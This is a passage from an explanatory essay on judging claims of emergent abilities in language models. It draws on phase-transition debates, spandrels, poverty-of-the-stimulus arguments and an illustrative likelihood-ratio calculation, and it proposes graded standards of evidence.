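*Emergence* (2025), a survey that runs from physics to computer science, takes a more favourable view of scaling and credits the 2022 paper on emergent abilities with making the comparison to a phase transition "concrete and rigorous". Krakauer and colleagues object that a physical phase transition typically depends on a single quantity, such as temperature, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines huge numbers of interdependent weights and words. They also doubt that jumps in accuracy reflect any reorganisation inside the network. They are right that finding out requires looking inside the network, since the scoring method alone can produce a jump.

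Their own example of possible compression is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. They are cautious even about this example, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and they consider the evidence that the network relies on it weak. The evidence that the model relies on the belief slot is better, since replacing the slot's contents changed the model's answers.

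### Is it just learning?

Krakauer and colleagues think that "learning" is a better word for most of what people call emergence in language models. In what they call "knowledge-out" systems, simple parts following simple rules produce complex results. A quartz crystal, for example, generates a voltage under pressure, although nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, take in structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts every weight in a language model individually, using text that already contains a great deal of knowledge. If training has in effect programmed an ability, they see little reason to call it emergent.

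They don't rule out emergence in knowledge-in systems. Their examples include flocking birds, whose simple evolved habits together produce the flock's coordinated movement. By this standard, the shared name in the naming game is a better candidate for emergence than belief-tracking. Training shaped each agent, but researchers could predict the group's choice from a single agent's measured responses, without following billions of weights.

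Belief-tracking raises a difficulty. Krakauer and colleagues describe folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, as a successful compressed theory, because it predicts behaviour without any neuroscience. A model that used such a theory would seem to meet their standard, but it could have taken the theory from its training text, since people have been writing down folk psychology for thousands of years. Krakauer and colleagues argue that the more information about the world language contains, the weaker claims of emergence become.

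Someone who prefers the looser usage has two good replies. The first is that "learning" is too broad a term. A model learns warmth from replies that a developer chose for their warmth, but it may learn to track characters' beliefs because this helps it predict stories. Calling both "learning" hides the difference between what the developer set out to train and what the model picked up anyway. The second is that finding a compressed mechanism doesn't show how it arose, since deliberate training could produce the same one. Krakauer and colleagues' standard is valuable for judging what kind of ability a model has, but a claim about the ability's origin needs separate evidence.

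Another reply concerns how general an ability has to be. Krakauer and colleagues reserve "emergent intelligence" for solving a broad range of problems with a few compressed ideas, often by analogy. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, objects that this would exclude most human expertise. In one experiment, people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. They could solve this the same way, by sending weak rays from several directions, but only 3 of 15 people found the solution without being told that the story was relevant. In another version, everyone who was told to use the story succeeded. Experts can be just as inflexible. Skilled bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to arbitrary rule changes.

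Kilov concludes that a large collection of narrow skills could amount to general intelligence. That is a reasonable argument for calling a model intelligent even if it follows characters' beliefs in most stories but fails when the boxes are transparent. It doesn't show that the ability emerged, because a patchy ability may still have been trained in.

### By-products and adaptations

Biologists have a similar dispute about origins. In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticised colleagues who divided an organism into separate traits and invented an adaptive story for each. These colleagues explained even imperfect traits as adaptive compromises between competing needs. The title refers to St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Building a dome this way always leaves tapering spaces between the arches, called spandrels.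 Artists filled the spandrels at St Mark's with mosaics, which fit so well that the spaces might seem to have been made for them.

In biologists' terms, a model's ability to track what people believe is an adaptation if the model learned it because it lowered the loss. The ability is a spandrel if it is a side effect of learning to keep versions of events apart for other reasons, such as following computer code. Nobody specified the ability in either case, so both count as emerged. But if researchers remove every story about mistaken beliefs from the training text, an adaptation to those stories should disappear, while a spandrel should survive.

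*Emergence of Scale-Free Syntax Networks* (2007) lists three marks of a spandrel: it results from the rules by which something is built, has definite, non-random features, and reveals some of those rules in its structure. The extra errors made by Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models fit this description well, because they follow the pattern one would expect from training on replies full of validation.

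*Phenotypic spandrel* (2015), a study of how immune cells recognise molecules, points out that spandrels are hard to identify in nature without detailed historical records and comparisons. They are easier to identify in simulated evolution, because researchers can watch the trait arise. Researchers can do the same with models that have public checkpoints. Without such evidence, the argument that belief-tracking helps a model predict stories is only a plausible adaptive story, of the kind that Gould and Lewontin warned against.

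### Abilities that seem to exceed their input

People also argue for emergence by pointing out that a model can do something its training text didn't teach. Linguists have debated an argument of this form, the "poverty of the stimulus", for more than half a century. In *Language and Mind*, Chomsky (1968) proposed working out what a speaker knows and comparing it with the data the speaker learned from. He suggested studying people's implicit "theory of human action", an idea close to theory of mind, in the same way.

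Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, explains Chomsky's best-known example. To turn "The man who is tall is in the room" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. Moving the first would give "Is the man who tall is in the room?", a mistake that, according to Chomsky, children never make. Yet Chomsky thought that a person might go for years without hearing a sentence that showed which rule was right. The argument has five steps:

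1. Children acquire a certain piece of knowledge.
2. They hear only certain sentences.
3. They have certain general methods of learning.
4. Those methods could not get the knowledge from those sentences, so something innate must contribute.
5. The innate contribution is specific to language.

As Dupre notes, the fifth step needs its own argument, because the first four show only that something is missing. For a language model, the missing source could be post-training, the prompt, the network's architecture or text that nobody thought was relevant. A gap between input and outcome also isn't unusual. In *Poverty of Stimulus*, Chomsky describes an "enormous gap" of this kind in every form of biological growth.

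The fourth step has caused the most trouble. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, examined four standard examples and found that none held up. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied that even if the relevant sentences exist, there may be too few to learn from. Claims about theory of mind in language models are harder to defend, because the models' training text contains an enormous number of stories about people with mistaken beliefs.

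Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, suggest that neural networks can help to measure what a given body of text can teach. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* shows how much this depends on the learner. After the researchers removed direct examples of four grammatical phenomena from 10 million words of text, transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, still beat chance on all four. Their scores ranged from 53% on words such as "herself" to 78% on "wanna", where chance was 50%. With 50 million words, they scored 65% on "herself" and similar words, while a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four scored 43%. A claim that a text could not have taught an ability therefore has to specify the learner. Beating chance is also a low standard, and children learned most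 of these phenomena from less language.

### Combining the results

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a result would be under two explanations, which makes it useful for combining different kinds of evidence. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a base model learned its answers by imitating false-belief stories or its belief-tracking emerged from other text. The following probabilities are invented for illustration.

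| Result | If it emerged | If it is imitation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes new test items | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| The ability survives removal of the stories | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 |

A model that has imitated many such stories will usually pass new ones too, so passing hardly favours either explanation. If the ability survives retraining without those stories, that is much stronger evidence for emergence, because an imitator would have had nothing to imitate. The probability of this result is above zero under imitation, since the filter might miss some stories, and only 0.6 under emergence, since the retrained model might fail for other reasons, such as too little training.

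To combine the results, the investigator starts with the odds of emergence before the tests and multiplies them by each ratio:

odds after = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2.

If the investigator initially gives emergence a probability of 20%, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the system passes the new items, the odds rise to about 0.32, a probability of 24%. If the ability also survives removal, they rise to about 3.9, or 79%.

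If the ability disappears instead, the ratio for the removal test is (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.05), or about 0.42, and the probability of emergence falls from 24% to about 12%. With these numbers, failing the test is weaker evidence against emergence than passing it is for emergence.

Matching the effect of one successful removal would take ten independent sets of new items, because 1.29 to the tenth power is about 12. In practice, even ten sets would not be enough, because multiplying the ratios is valid only if, under each explanation, one result doesn't make the next more likely. A model that passes one set of stories about moved objects will probably pass another for the same reason, so the second set adds little evidence.

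The calculation also depends heavily on how good the experiment is. If the filter missed enough material to give an imitator a 30% chance of passing after removal, the ratio would fall from 12 to 2 and the final probability from 79% to 39%. The calculation can give the wrong answer if the true explanation isn't one of the two. If the developer post-trained the model on belief questions after the removal, the model could pass both tests even though neither explanation was right. The investigator should therefore test the base model.

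Realistic probabilities would have to come from models whose training history is known. Researchers could train several models to imitate belief stories and count how many pass each test. For some popular evidence, such as how widely an ability transfers, nobody has collected the data needed to calculate a ratio.

### Grading a claim

These grades run from weak to strong. A claim at any grade should also meet the grades below it, since there is no point in tracing the origin of an ability that fails basic controls.

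1. **The model scores well on a published test.** This rules out only that it can't produce the right answers. It may have memorised them or used a shortcut.
2. **It passes altered items and controls that balance the known shortcuts.** This rules out those shortcuts, but not recall or deliberate training.
3. **It passes tests in an unfamiliar format, and a search of the training text finds no copies.** This rules out recall of the exact items and makes recall of the format unlikely.
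4. **The base model has the ability without a prompt that supplies it.** This rules out post-training and the prompt as the original source. The developer may still have chosen pretraining text that taught it.
5. **Checkpoints show that the model came to use a mechanism it had first developed for something else.** This rules out a separate set of shortcuts and makes it unlikely that examples of the ability built the mechanism.
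6. **The ability survives removal of the suspected source, in several training runs and with proper controls.** This rules out that source as necessary, including any examples of that kind that the developer added on purpose.
7. **Other researchers get the same result with a different model family and after removing other likely sources.** This rules out a lucky run or a peculiarity of one body of text, and leaves few places for a hidden source.

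Agents trained from scratch have no training text that they could recall or researchers could remove, so the sixth grade of evidence requires changing their reward and environment. For a claim about a group, researchers also need to compare its members with agents working alone. A measurement of synergy can add support.

### When to withdraw a claim

Some results should lead a claimant to give up the claim, or at least the part that the result contradicts:

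- The answers don't depend on what the other agent knows once the test balances the shortcuts. There is then no demonstrated ability whose origin needs explaining.
- The developer's records show that a reward, chosen examples or a system prompt specified the ability.
- Deleting one instruction from the prompt makes the behaviour disappear. The claimant may still say that the model can follow the instruction.
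- The ability is missing from a base model that copes well with the test format, and it appears after post-training on similar tasks.
- Removing the suspected text eliminates the ability but leaves grammar and story comprehension intact, while removing a random selection of the same size does no such damage. The claimant can no longer say that the ability arose without examples.
- Agents show the behaviour just as often alone as in a group. It may still have emerged in each agent, but not from their interaction.

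Before running the experiments, anyone making the claim should decide which of these results they would accept. Afterwards, it is too easy to blame a failed removal on a small model or a failed control on one confusing word. Such explanations are sometimes correct, as when a stray space changed davinci-003's answer about the transparent bag, but each one needs its own test.
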